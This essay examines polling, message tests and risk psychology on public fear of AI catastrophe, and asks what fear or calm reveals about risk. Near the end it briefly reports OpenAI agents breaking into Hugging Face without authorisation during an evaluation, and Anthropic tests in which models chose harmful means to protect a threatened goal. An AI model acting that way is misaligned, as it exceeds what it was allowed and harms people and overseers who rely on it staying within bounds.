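| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Their top two issues | 6% |
| Blue Rose Research, January 2026 | The importance of 39 issues | 29th |
| Public First, published June 2026 | Their top concerns for the next five years | Just over a third |

People tend to answer Gallup's question with problems they already have, and in the same survey 26% named the government and 17% the cost of living. Public First asked about the next five years, which makes a predicted harm much more likely to come up. In that survey, AI ranked above immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry. Many respondents described AI that "takes control" as a major source of anxiety, but job losses and misuse were also common concerns. Views varied widely across the 15 countries surveyed, with Americans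 and Canadians the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society and Nigerians the most optimistic.

An earlier survey by the Seismic Foundation shows the same contrast between concern and salience outside the United States. In June 2025 the foundation questioned about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the US, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for the foundation, report that people ranked AI as less important than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Online searches for "AI extinction" had also stayed very low. Yet around 60% of respondents said they were concerned about losing control of AI, in line with other polls.

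However, low salience isn't evidence that people feel no fear. Plenty of people are afraid of flying, but hardly anyone would tell Gallup it's the country's most important problem. People also choose issues by what they think politicians can fix, and someone who can't afford the rent has good reason to name the cost of living, whatever they believe about AI.

### Whether anyone has measured the fear

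Landymore reported in a 2026 headline that a majority of Americans are terrified of AI, while Hedrih (2026) reported the opposite in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*. The Politico result behind Landymore's headline concerns what people believe AI could do, not whether they are terrified. The study behind Hedrih's did ask about worry, and most of its 402 participants disagreed with the statement "I worry that AI will take over the world". But they answered in June 2023, and some had just spent at least ten minutes talking to a chatbot.

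Rethink Priorities made the most careful attempt to separate worry from concern, also in 2023. Its researchers pointed out that people who say they are "concerned" about extinction might mean that it is probable, that it would be terrible or that they feel anxious about it, so they asked how much people worry in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI. Of the respondents, 72% said a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% said a lot or more. A YouGov poll at about the same time had found far more people, 46%, very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race, though this is only one of the harms that the question about daily worry covered.

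People who expected AI to do more harm than good were especially likely to worry, and this expectation was more closely linked to worry than the belief that AI might cause extinction. Rethink Priorities suggests that job losses and similar harms cause more worry because they are easier to imagine, as the theories of affect would predict. It also offers a more mundane explanation, that a question about overall good and harm captures every reason a person might have for worrying.

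Daily worry may be higher now than in 2023. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds from surveys in more than 30 countries that nervousness about AI is growing. Nervousness is a feeling, but people can be nervous about AI without thinking of catastrophe, and almost no poll measures fear of AI catastrophe itself.

### Which prediction fits better

The prediction that people feel too little fear fits the pattern better, but only in a weak form. People don't dismiss the danger. In the United States, 38% are "very concerned" about AI and human survival, not far below the 44% who worry "a great deal" about climate change, which has had decades of news coverage and visible damage. But people rank catastrophe below other harms from AI, and AI below other problems, and the limited evidence on daily worry suggests that most people seldom thought about it in 2023.

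Job loss is much more prominent than catastrophe in people's first reactions to AI, although it kills nobody directly. People know what losing a job is like, and many can picture it happening to them. AI catastrophe seems to frighten people less than its place on the dread scale would suggest.

Most people may also be calm because they don't think extinction is likely, which would explain their calm without a theory about missing feelings. A better test of that theory is the quarter of voters who think extinction is likely but don't put AI among their top issues. Some of them may have picked an answer without believing it, and others may think extinction is centuries away or that voting won't help. A pollster could take the old question from the hazard surveys and ask this group whether they can think calmly about AI escaping human control or dread it at gut level, then ask the same about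 nuclear power. If they dread both equally, fear of AI catastrophe is already common among people who believe in it, and something else explains why they don't rank AI higher.

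## Whether warnings or incidents raise concern about AI

Hardly any studies measure fear of AI catastrophe directly. Researchers have instead asked people which warnings would make them act, how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe and how likely extinction is, and have tracked online searches after news stories. On these measures, warnings about extinction have a small effect. Incidents may have a larger effect on people who hear about them, but the best evidence for this comes from a few focus groups.

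### Which warnings people say would make them act

Trippenbach and colleagues based their case against warnings of extinction mostly on psychological theory, but they also tested messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wanted to find out which messages would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 short messages about AI, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling.

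Market researchers call this best-worst method maximum difference scaling. A message gets a positive score if people pick it as the best more often than as the worst, and a score of zero if they do both equally often. Because people have to choose, they can't call every message very important, as they often do on ordinary rating scales. Each participant saw 60 messages, counting repeats, so any one message came up about three times, usually alongside different messages.

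Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. The paper's summary describes existential risk as the worst theme across all demographics, but in the detailed results it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The method only ranks messages against each other, so last place doesn't show that a message had no effect. Someone who found all 18 alarming would still have to pick a worst one 15 times, as would someone who found them all dull.

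The test also didn't measure fear or action. A person might dread extinction more than unemployment but think a petition about jobs is more likely to achieve something. Nobody had to sign a petition, either. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw the threat to their own job as a political matter, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. So the winning theme may lead to less political action than its score suggests.

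The organisations behind the test also campaign on AI, and the paper recommends talking about jobs and children to win rules that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. The researchers take extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about it to fail. But the three messages they tested cover very little of what a campaigner could say about extinction, and none of them included a picture.

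Vividness was not enough to make a warning work. Stories did poorly, and plain statements of a risk to jobs or children did better than storytelling that the researchers describe as vivid but detached. One message on mental health read, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." People rejected it so often that it lowered the score of the whole theme. The theme of a message also mattered more than how it presented the danger.

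Perhaps most people can already picture losing a job, so a message about jobs doesn't need a story. A stranger's trouble with a chatbot may be easy to picture too, but it has little to do with most readers' lives. An effect of personal relevance would fit the breast cancer leaflet that told women they were at risk themselves. Personal danger can't be the whole explanation, though, because messages about children were also the second choice of people who weren't parents.

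### Reading headlines about extinction

To learn whether a warning changes anyone's mind, researchers need to compare people who read it with people who didn't, which a ranking doesn't do. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) made this comparison in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, included 3,000 Americans. The second, that May, included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, included 4,800 Americans.

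Three groups of participants each read five headlines, with a few opening lines for each. One group read about AI threatening humanity, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the tone would be similar across the groups.

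Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe and of causing present harms. The later experiments also asked how likely these outcomes were in the next ten years and how large their impact would be. The table shows how reading about extinction changed the ratings. The last column accounts for the number of tests, because the researchers had registered 69 predictions in advance, enough for several to come true by chance.

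| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Change | Statistically significant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
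| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of present harms | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | Just short |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

Five headlines moved people's view of what AI could do by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. That is a small effect, but the headlines took only a few minutes to read, and most people in the control group had probably seen similar ones before. The June result, on a ten-point scale, is only about half as large relative to the length of the scale.

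These ratings measure beliefs about AI, and someone can decide that AI is more capable of causing a catastrophe without feeling more afraid of one. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people about their feelings towards AI and whether they would sign a petition for responsible AI development. The answers would be more direct evidence about fear and action, but the main article doesn't include them.

The researchers mainly wanted to test the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. If people had a fixed amount of worry, reading about extinction should have made present harms seem less serious. The only sign of this was the drop of 0.42 in May, which did not recur in the larger June experiment. Participants still rated present harms as more likely than a catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

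The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the experiments to support the broader claim that different worries about AI tend to strengthen each other. The evidence for this is weak, because reading about extinction clearly raised the ratings for present harms only in the February experiment, and by less than it raised the ratings for catastrophe.

The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments also can't show what happens to money and political attention. A regulator with a small staff may have to choose between testing for dangerous capabilities and investigating biased hiring software, even if the public worries about both.

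### A talk, a scenario and their audiences

An hour of argument might raise more concern than a few headlines. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In March 2026 Soares gave a short talk about it at Harvard, then discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after.

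Respondents estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power if AI companies can proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 didn't change it. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

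This audience was far from typical. Its members had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and they arrived thinking the chance of disaster was about 50%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The study also had no control group, and its results leave out about half of the audience. Some people may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker, who co-wrote the study.

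Newcomers' estimates moved most. Of the 15 people who said they had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Kestin and Soares conclude that such events are most likely to change newcomers' minds. That is plausible, but they asked people about their earlier knowledge only after the event. People who had just learned a lot might have underestimated how much they knew before, which would produce some of the same pattern.

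The survey didn't ask whether anyone was afraid. Fear also seems to respond least to changes like a rise from 50% to 57%, because the people involved already thought the catastrophe was possible.

The best-known written scenario is *AI 2027*, published in 2025, which describes month by month how self-improving AI could escape human control. It gives readers much more to picture than a probability does. Trippenbach and colleagues say that it briefly attracted media attention, but they expect most people to find it unrealistic. They didn't test this on readers, and they acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the psychological barriers they describe apply to AI.

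### Searches after a warning and after three deaths

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement that the world should make it a priority to keep AI from wiping out humanity, as it does with dangers like nuclear war and pandemics. Kestin and Soares cite a YouGov poll from that July in which 70% of American voters agreed with the statement.

Few people looked for more information, however. Using Google's data on worldwide searches from August 2021 to September 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the statement came out, but even the peak was very low. An international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England that November had little effect on these searches.

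Reports of suicides by people who had used chatbots drew a much stronger response. Searches for "AI suicide" rose in April 2023, October 2024 and August 2025, when news organisations covered the deaths of a man in Belgium, a 14-year-old in Florida and a 16-year-old in California. The last rise was large and sudden, and searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero until then, rose at the same time.

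Trippenbach and colleagues attribute this to how easily people can imagine such a death and connect it with their own family. Before the news from California, 69% of parents in the Seismic Foundation's survey already worried that their child might form a romantic relationship with an AI. In later focus groups, people repeatedly brought up the two teenagers as examples of the worst that could happen.

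The comparison favours the deaths, though, because "AI suicide" is an obvious phrase to type after reading one of these stories, whereas a person alarmed by the 2023 statement might search for the name of someone who signed it. Far more people had also used a chatbot by 2025. Searches show that a story caught people's attention, but some come from curiosity, so they are weaker evidence than a measure of fear. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that searches are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting political engagement.

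### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Nobody died, but AI systems had done something harmful that their developer hadn't authorised, and arguments about AI catastrophe start from this possibility.

The research firm Engagious happened to be testing messages about AI at the time. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen to a script.

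In late July, the script said people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. Before the second round in August, more details of the break-in became public, and Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of what had happened. Engagious reports that the new script was much more persuasive. Participants no longer saw warnings about the future as scaremongering, and many were horrified.

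This is the most direct evidence that an incident can raise concern about AI catastrophe, and it fits Weber's view that experience persuades people better than description does. The participants had only heard a description, but it was of a real event, and they didn't have to trust an executive's forecast to believe it.

The evidence is rough because Engagious gives no figures for the effect and had changed other parts of the script too. For example, it dropped the argument that AI makes people dumber, which hadn't worked because users didn't think this was happening to them, and argued instead that AI is dehumanising. It also acknowledged in the second script that the danger sounds like Hollywood science fiction, which may have made sceptics more receptive.

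After hearing about the break-in, focus group participants mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot* and episodes of *Star Trek*. The script's reference to Hollywood probably prompted some of this. Still, their responses suggest that old films can make a warning more effective once people have a reason to believe it. *The Day After Tomorrow* gave viewers in Norwich something to picture but made climate change seem less likely to affect them. The focus group participants already had images from films, and the incident may have made those images believable.

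Belief in a catastrophe made less difference to people's views on policy. In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks.

### What the polls of 2026 can show

Most of the people in the focus groups hadn't heard of the break-in before they arrived, so it is unlikely to have changed national opinion much in the first few weeks.

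The surveys taken around that time can't measure any change. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the best baseline. The centre surveyed about 1,300 Americans in February and March, and repeated many of the questions between 16 June and 19 July, before the full extent of the break-in became public. If it asks them again, it can compare answers from before and after the news. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports a larger survey of 5,154 adults, but the interviews ran from 5 July to 1 August, so the results combine answers from before and after the news.

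The Quinnipiac University Poll surveyed Americans in March and September, but its March figure measures concern about AI in general and its September figure measures concern about human survival, so comparing them can't show whether the break-in changed how concerned people were.

Differences in poll wording can hide the effect of an event. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a Yahoo News and YouGov poll from October 2025 in which 53% of Americans thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. In The Argument's poll about seven months later, 27% of registered voters thought extinction from AI was likely. The gap probably reflects the different wording, not half of the believers changing their minds. If an incident had persuaded 5% of people between the two polls, this comparison would not show it.

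Even a clear rise in concern between spring and autumn wouldn't show that the break-in caused it, because industry insiders gave alarming public warnings in September. As SmarterArticles recounts, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned on 8 September and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Days later, a senior safety researcher at a leading company put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten.

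News organisations around the world reported the warnings, and several polls followed. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported on 16 September that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) came out less than a week later. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also appeared after a week of warnings.

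Concern about AI was rising long before the September warnings. YouGov (2025) found that more Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race than in March of that year. Gallup found that the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 73% to 79% between 2025 and 2026. The warnings may have added to this trend, or they may only have prompted editors to commission polls that would have found similar results a month earlier.

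SmarterArticles notes that many people read the warnings and then, perhaps within the hour, asked a chatbot to draft an email. This is weak evidence that the warnings failed to frighten them, because even a terrified person has little reason to stop using chatbots when one person's use has almost no effect on whether AI causes a catastrophe. Gallup's question about the country's most important problem is a better guide to whether the warnings changed people's priorities, and hardly anyone named technology that autumn.

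The longest comparison, from 2023 to September 2026, is in YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Only liberals became more concerned, although both groups had seen AI become far more capable and could read about the same incidents.

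This looks a lot like the history of worry about climate change, and it suggests that people now get signals about AI from their own political side. Conservatives in the focus groups were unmoved by warnings from technology executives but took the break-in seriously, perhaps because they didn't need to trust the messenger as much. If that is right, incidents could raise concern among people whom warnings haven't persuaded, provided they hear about the incidents from a source they already trust.

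In October 2026, security researchers using AI models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, and the BBC and others temporarily limited access to their sites ("PHP2Shell postmortem", TechTarget, December 2026). None of the polls described here can show how people reacted to the flaws. An AP-NORC poll found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*), but it came out about two weeks before the emergency fixes, so it is only a baseline.

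There is some reason to think the reaction was weak. People who couldn't open a website that week saw an error message with no sign that AI was involved. As with a flood and climate change, someone would have had to explain the connection to them. The explanation is also less frightening than it might be, because people had used AI to find the flaws so that others could fix them.

### Whether concern about a visible harm spreads

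Campaigners who talk about AI's harms to jobs and children hope that concern about these harms will also lead to action on catastrophe. That concern might make people fear catastrophe more, or it might lead them to support rules that happen to reduce the risk.

There is very little evidence on the first. Hoes and Gilardi could have tested it, because one of their groups read only about present harms, but the estimates in their article are for the group that read about extinction. In August 2025, searches for "AI extinction" rose a little at about the same time as searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply, and Trippenbach and colleagues think the two were connected. But they place the small rise in mid-August and the press coverage in late August, so it isn't clear that the coverage came first.

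Among the filmgoers in Norwich, worry about the climate seemed to spread to similar dangers. If the same holds for AI, an incident should raise more concern about catastrophe the more it resembles one. The break-in involved AI agents acting against their developer's wishes, so it resembles a larger loss of control. A teenager's death after long conversations with a chatbot is far more upsetting, but a parent can conclude from it that children need protection from chatbots without thinking about extinction. Job losses resemble a loss of control even less, since they happen when AI does what its owners want.

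Trippenbach and colleagues rely more on the second way. They argue that anger about suicides linked to chatbots could lead to pre-release safety tests, independent audits and legal liability, which governments could later use against larger dangers. They compare this with how separate campaigns on air quality, wildlife and energy grew into a single environmental agenda. But they admit that the response could stop at age limits for chatbots.

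That strategy doesn't require anyone to fear a catastrophe, and support for regulation is already broad. In the September survey by Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies, a larger share than were concerned about human survival. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI. But politicians can safely ignore a policy that most voters support if few of them base their vote on it. A visible harm may help by making AI a more important issue to voters, even if they never connect the harm with extinction.

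## What fear or calm shows about the size of a risk

Campaigners who try to raise concern about AI believe the danger is large enough to justify it. Whether they are right is a separate question from whether people feel the danger or whether anyone should try to make them feel it. People can easily confuse these questions, because someone who feels no fear may take that as a sign that there is no danger.

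### Calm as evidence of safety

According to the psychology of risk, people tend to stay calm about dangers that they can't picture, that seem years away and that have never hurt anyone they know, but none of this makes a danger less deadly. If people would probably be calm about a hazard whether or not it was serious, their calm is weak evidence that it isn't. Arguing that AI catastrophe can't be a serious risk because hardly anyone is worried about it is therefore a poor reason to dismiss the risk.

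An example with invented numbers shows how weak the evidence can be. Imagine 1,000 possible hazards that are all hard to picture. A hundred of them are serious, so the chance that any one of them is serious is 10%. Suppose the public stays calm about 80% of the serious hazards and 90% of the others. People are then calm about 80 serious hazards and 810 others, so the chance that a hazard they are calm about is serious is 80 in 890, or about 9%. The same calculation, using Bayes' theorem, is:

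P(serious, given calm) = (0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 0.09

Learning that the public is calm lowers the estimate by only one percentage point. If fear followed danger more closely, so that people stayed calm about just 20% of the serious hazards, the same news would lower the estimate to about 2%. Nobody has measured these percentages for real hazards.

The argument removes a reason for comfort, but it gives no reason to think that a hazard is serious. In the example, calm still lowers the estimate slightly. Weber relied on scientific assessments, not the public's lack of worry, as evidence that global warming was dangerous. She then used psychology to explain why people weren't more worried. Without those assessments, her explanation would have applied equally well to something harmless.

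### Alarm as evidence of danger

Dread also has causes unrelated to the size of a risk. Sunstein (2001), in *The Laws of Fear*, describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency compared the public's views on health risks with its own experts' views in the late 1980s. The public's main concerns included radioactive waste, nuclear accidents, industrial pollution of waterways and hazardous waste sites. The experts rated none of these as a high concern, but they did give that rating to radon and indoor air pollution, which the public ranked lowest. If the experts were right, the public was alarmed about some smaller risks and calm about some larger ones.

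Alarm can change while a danger stays the same. Parents in New York demanded that schools remove asbestos, although experts thought the risk was small. When the work closed schools for weeks, many parents decided that the asbestos could stay. The experts could have been wrong, but parents learned nothing new about the danger from the closures, only how disruptive removal was.

Fear also spreads between people. Sunstein points out that talking about a risk makes it more vivid, and that people talk more about vivid risks. A million frightened people may therefore have caught their fear from a few sources, so their fear isn't a million independent pieces of evidence.

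Alarm can still be more informative than calm. In the example, people are alarmed about 20 serious hazards and 90 others, so their alarm raises the chance that a hazard is serious from 10% to 18%. Alarm is stronger evidence here because it is unusual for this kind of hazard. The table adds a second invented case, a hazard that people dread easily. In both cases, the hazard starts with a 10% chance of being serious.

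| Kind of hazard | Public reaction | Chance of the reaction if serious | Chance if not serious | New estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard to picture | Calm | 80% | 90% | 9% |
| Hard to picture | Alarm | 20% | 10% | 18% |
| Easy to dread | Calm | 10% | 20% | 5% |
| Easy to dread | Alarm | 90% | 80% | 11% |

Research on fear supports treating AI catastrophe as either kind, so it is hard to decide how much weight either reaction deserves.

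Experts' alarm is usually better evidence than the public's, because experts know more about the hazard. But their feelings can still influence their judgements, as the toxicologists' dislike of certain chemicals seemed to do. Sunstein also reports that women toxicologists in Britain rated risks as more serious than their male colleagues did. People who fear AI may be more likely to study its dangers, and people who like it to build it, so a poll of either group would partly reflect who had joined it.

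The Ethics Centre, an Australian non-profit, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that made modern AI possible, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within thirty years at 10–20%. The estimate deserves attention because Hinton understands the technology well. But it depends partly on how companies and governments will behave, which is outside his field, so his reasons are better evidence of the size of the risk than how worried he is.

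### Comparing warnings about climate change and AI

Climate change is a serious hazard that left much of the public calm. As with AI, specialists used models and theory to warn of harm before most people could see any. The scientists were right that the world would keep warming, so public calm was a poor guide to the size of the risk.

This supports the argument from missing feeling, but it doesn't show that warnings about AI are right. Anyone who picks climate change as the comparison already knows how that warning turned out, and people remember successful warnings better than false alarms. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, but famine on that scale didn't happen. To find out how reliable such warnings are, a researcher would have to collect them all, including the forgotten ones, and count how many came true.

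Climate forecasts also have much better support than forecasts of AI catastrophe. Carbon dioxide traps heat according to well-tested physics, and thermometers have recorded the warming. *Climate change*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates the strength of the planet's response to changes such as added greenhouse gas. The panel combines computer models with the physics of feedbacks, climate records since 1800 and evidence from millions of years ago, so an error in one line of evidence will probably show up as a conflict with the others. Nobody can check an estimate of extinction from AI in this way, because there are no past cases and no tested theory of how systems much more capable than today's will behave.

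Specialists also agree much more about climate change than about AI catastrophe. Weber already described a growing consensus in 2006, whereas AI researchers in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of extinction or a similar disaster, and Hinton's figure is two to four times as high. The comparison is slightly unfair because climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet but are less certain about the worst outcomes, which are what the AI researchers were asked about. Disagreement among AI researchers isn't reassuring, since 5% would be an enormous risk if it were correct.

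*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an undergraduate's essay on the same forum, argues that people should find climate scientists' warnings more credible than AI researchers' because climate warnings don't resemble religious claims about the apocalypse. The conclusion is reasonable, but the resemblance is poor evidence for it, because a warning can sound like a prophecy and still be true. The lack of measurements and tested theory behind the AI warnings is a much better reason to doubt them.

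The difference in evidence used to be larger, because warnings about AI relied almost entirely on argument. They now also draw on what AI systems have done. The Ethics Centre describes tests by Anthropic in which models deliberately chose harmful ways to protect a goal that was under threat. The agents that broke into Hugging Face caused harm outside a test.

These cases are good evidence that capable AI systems sometimes pursue goals in ways their developers don't want, which is one step in the argument for catastrophe. They are much weaker evidence that future systems could do this on a scale that kills billions of people, or that nobody would be able to stop them. Anthropic's researchers also designed their tests to create a conflict, so the results can't show how common such behaviour is in ordinary use. Nobody has a tested method for predicting from a break-in whether AI will cause extinction,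 whereas climate scientists can use physics to forecast temperatures in 2100 from today's.

### Whether feelings help people judge risks

Even if fear and calm are both poor guides to the size of a risk, people may not be better off ignoring them. Damasio thinks people need feelings to choose well. Loewenstein and colleagues also cite experiments by Timothy Wilson and others in which people made worse decisions when they had to think systematically about the pros and cons, which suppressed their feelings.

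But feelings can also make decisions worse. In 2005 Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues, in *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion*, tested Loewenstein's earlier claim that people without fear would win a game where the frightening option was the better bet. They gave each participant $20 and 20 chances to invest a dollar on a coin toss. A losing toss cost the dollar, and a winning one paid $2.50. Each dollar invested returned $1.25 on average, so the best strategy was to invest every time.

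| Participants | Rounds in which they invested | Rounds in which they invested after a loss | Average final amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion | 83.7% | 85.2% | $25.70 |
| 19 healthy people | 57.6% | 40.5% | $22.80 |
| 7 patients with damage elsewhere in the brain | 60.7% | 37.1% | $20.07 |

Luck explains part of the difference in winnings, since people who invest in 83.7% of rounds would finish with only about $24.20 on average. Luck doesn't explain why losses discouraged the other participants from investing but not these patients. All 15 patients had done badly on the Iowa gambling task, so people without the usual emotional reactions did worse than others in that game and better in this one.

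Participants knew the odds of the coin toss, but players of the Iowa game had to discover which decks were bad. Shiv and colleagues say they don't know whether this difference explains the results. If it does, feelings may be most useful when nobody knows the odds, as with AI catastrophe. But players of the Iowa game could learn from repeated losses, which is impossible with extinction.

### Whether emotion should guide policy

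Sunstein argues that governments should usually follow statistical evidence rather than public fear, partly because people often get the facts wrong. In Slovic's studies, people overestimated deaths from tornadoes, botulism and homicide, and underestimated deaths from strokes, asthma and diabetes.

Slovic interprets public fear more generously. He thinks people have a "rival rationality" that considers things a death toll leaves out, such as whether those exposed can control the risk and whether it threatens future generations. Joe Biden, then a senator, took a similar view in 1994 when he questioned Stephen Breyer, a Supreme Court nominee. Breyer had proposed that a body of specialists should move resources from small risks to large ones. Biden said that Americans knew coal dust killed more people than nuclear reactors, but feared reactors more. He called it "incredibly presumptuous and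 elitist" to assume that a cost-benefit analysis would change their values.

*Uncertainty, Risk and Moral Emotions*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, criticises two approaches to risk. The technocratic approach ignores fear as irrational, while the populist approach follows even irrational fear because the public is entitled to decide. Both assume that emotion is opposed to reason, an assumption the philosopher Sabine Roeser rejects. *An Emotional Deliberation Approach to Risk* (Roeser and Pesch, 2016) argues that emotions can help people notice what matters morally. Indignation can alert them to a risk imposed without their consent, and sympathy can help them see that a risk falls unfairly on one group.

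One example is a plan to store captured carbon dioxide in the Dutch town of Barendrecht. Two government ministers attended a local debate and told the audience at the start that its views didn't really matter because the decision had already been made. People were furious, and the government eventually withdrew the plan. Their anger was a reasonable response to how the ministers had treated them, but it wasn't evidence about whether the gas would leak.

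The two sides therefore partly agree. Roeser and Pesch accept that emotions can cloud people's understanding of evidence, and Roeser (2019) adds that science and statistics must inform moral emotions about risk. Sunstein accepts that governments can reasonably pay special attention to dangers that are hard to avoid, cause special suffering or mainly affect children. Both sides would use science to estimate how many people a hazard could kill. They disagree more about how much the public should help decide which risks are acceptable. Roeser and Pesch want public debates that take emotions seriously, while Sunstein worries that more participation in technical decisions may simply increase fear.

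People may have good reason to be angry that a few AI companies are taking risks with everybody's lives, and that anger could justify demands for a say in the decision. But it can't show whether the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 20%.

It is harder to follow the experts when they have few cases to count. A critical review of Sunstein's *Risk and Reason* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes his view that it "remains unproven" that contamination at Love Canal, a toxic waste site in New York State, posed significant risks to anyone. This lack of proof is a weak reason for calm unless researchers have studied the site well enough to detect any harm. For AI catastrophe, there are no past cases to study.

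Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, makes an exception for situations in which people can't assign probabilities. He says they might then do well to focus on the worst case. They would follow the *maximin* rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, uses this rule to argue for precautionary regulation of AI, and its argument doesn't depend on anyone feeling afraid.

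But applied strictly, maximin could rule out nearly all advanced AI, along with its medical and economic benefits, even if extinction were extremely unlikely. It also requires some evidence that the worst case is realistic, because people can imagine a catastrophe for almost any technology. Lawfare limits the rule to nontrivial risks of catastrophe, so applying it still requires judging how likely the catastrophe is.

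### Whether people should be made afraid

A large risk doesn't by itself justify frightening people, because fear can do harm of its own. Loewenstein and colleagues begin their paper with a remark from 1996 that fear of Chernobyl had done more damage than Chernobyl itself. Weber thought that fear of terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had made Americans less concerned about the environment and civil liberties, though later evidence that people have a fixed pool of worry is weak. Sunstein warns that well-meaning campaigners can exploit people's neglect of probability as easily as selfish ones can, including to draw attention to problems that don't deserve it.

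Leaving people calm can also do harm if the danger is real and governments won't act without public pressure. Sunstein wants evidence to determine policy, but he advises governments to use vivid examples instead of statistics when they want people to protect themselves. Roeser calls emotions the missing link in communication about climate change, because they make people more aware of the problem and more willing to act.

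That advice is easiest to defend when scientists have already established the danger, as they have for climate change. Experts still disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and anyone trying to frighten people about it would have to mention the disagreement to be honest. Doing so may not weaken the warning much. The economist Kip Viscusi found that people who hear conflicting accounts of a danger tend to move towards the more alarming one.
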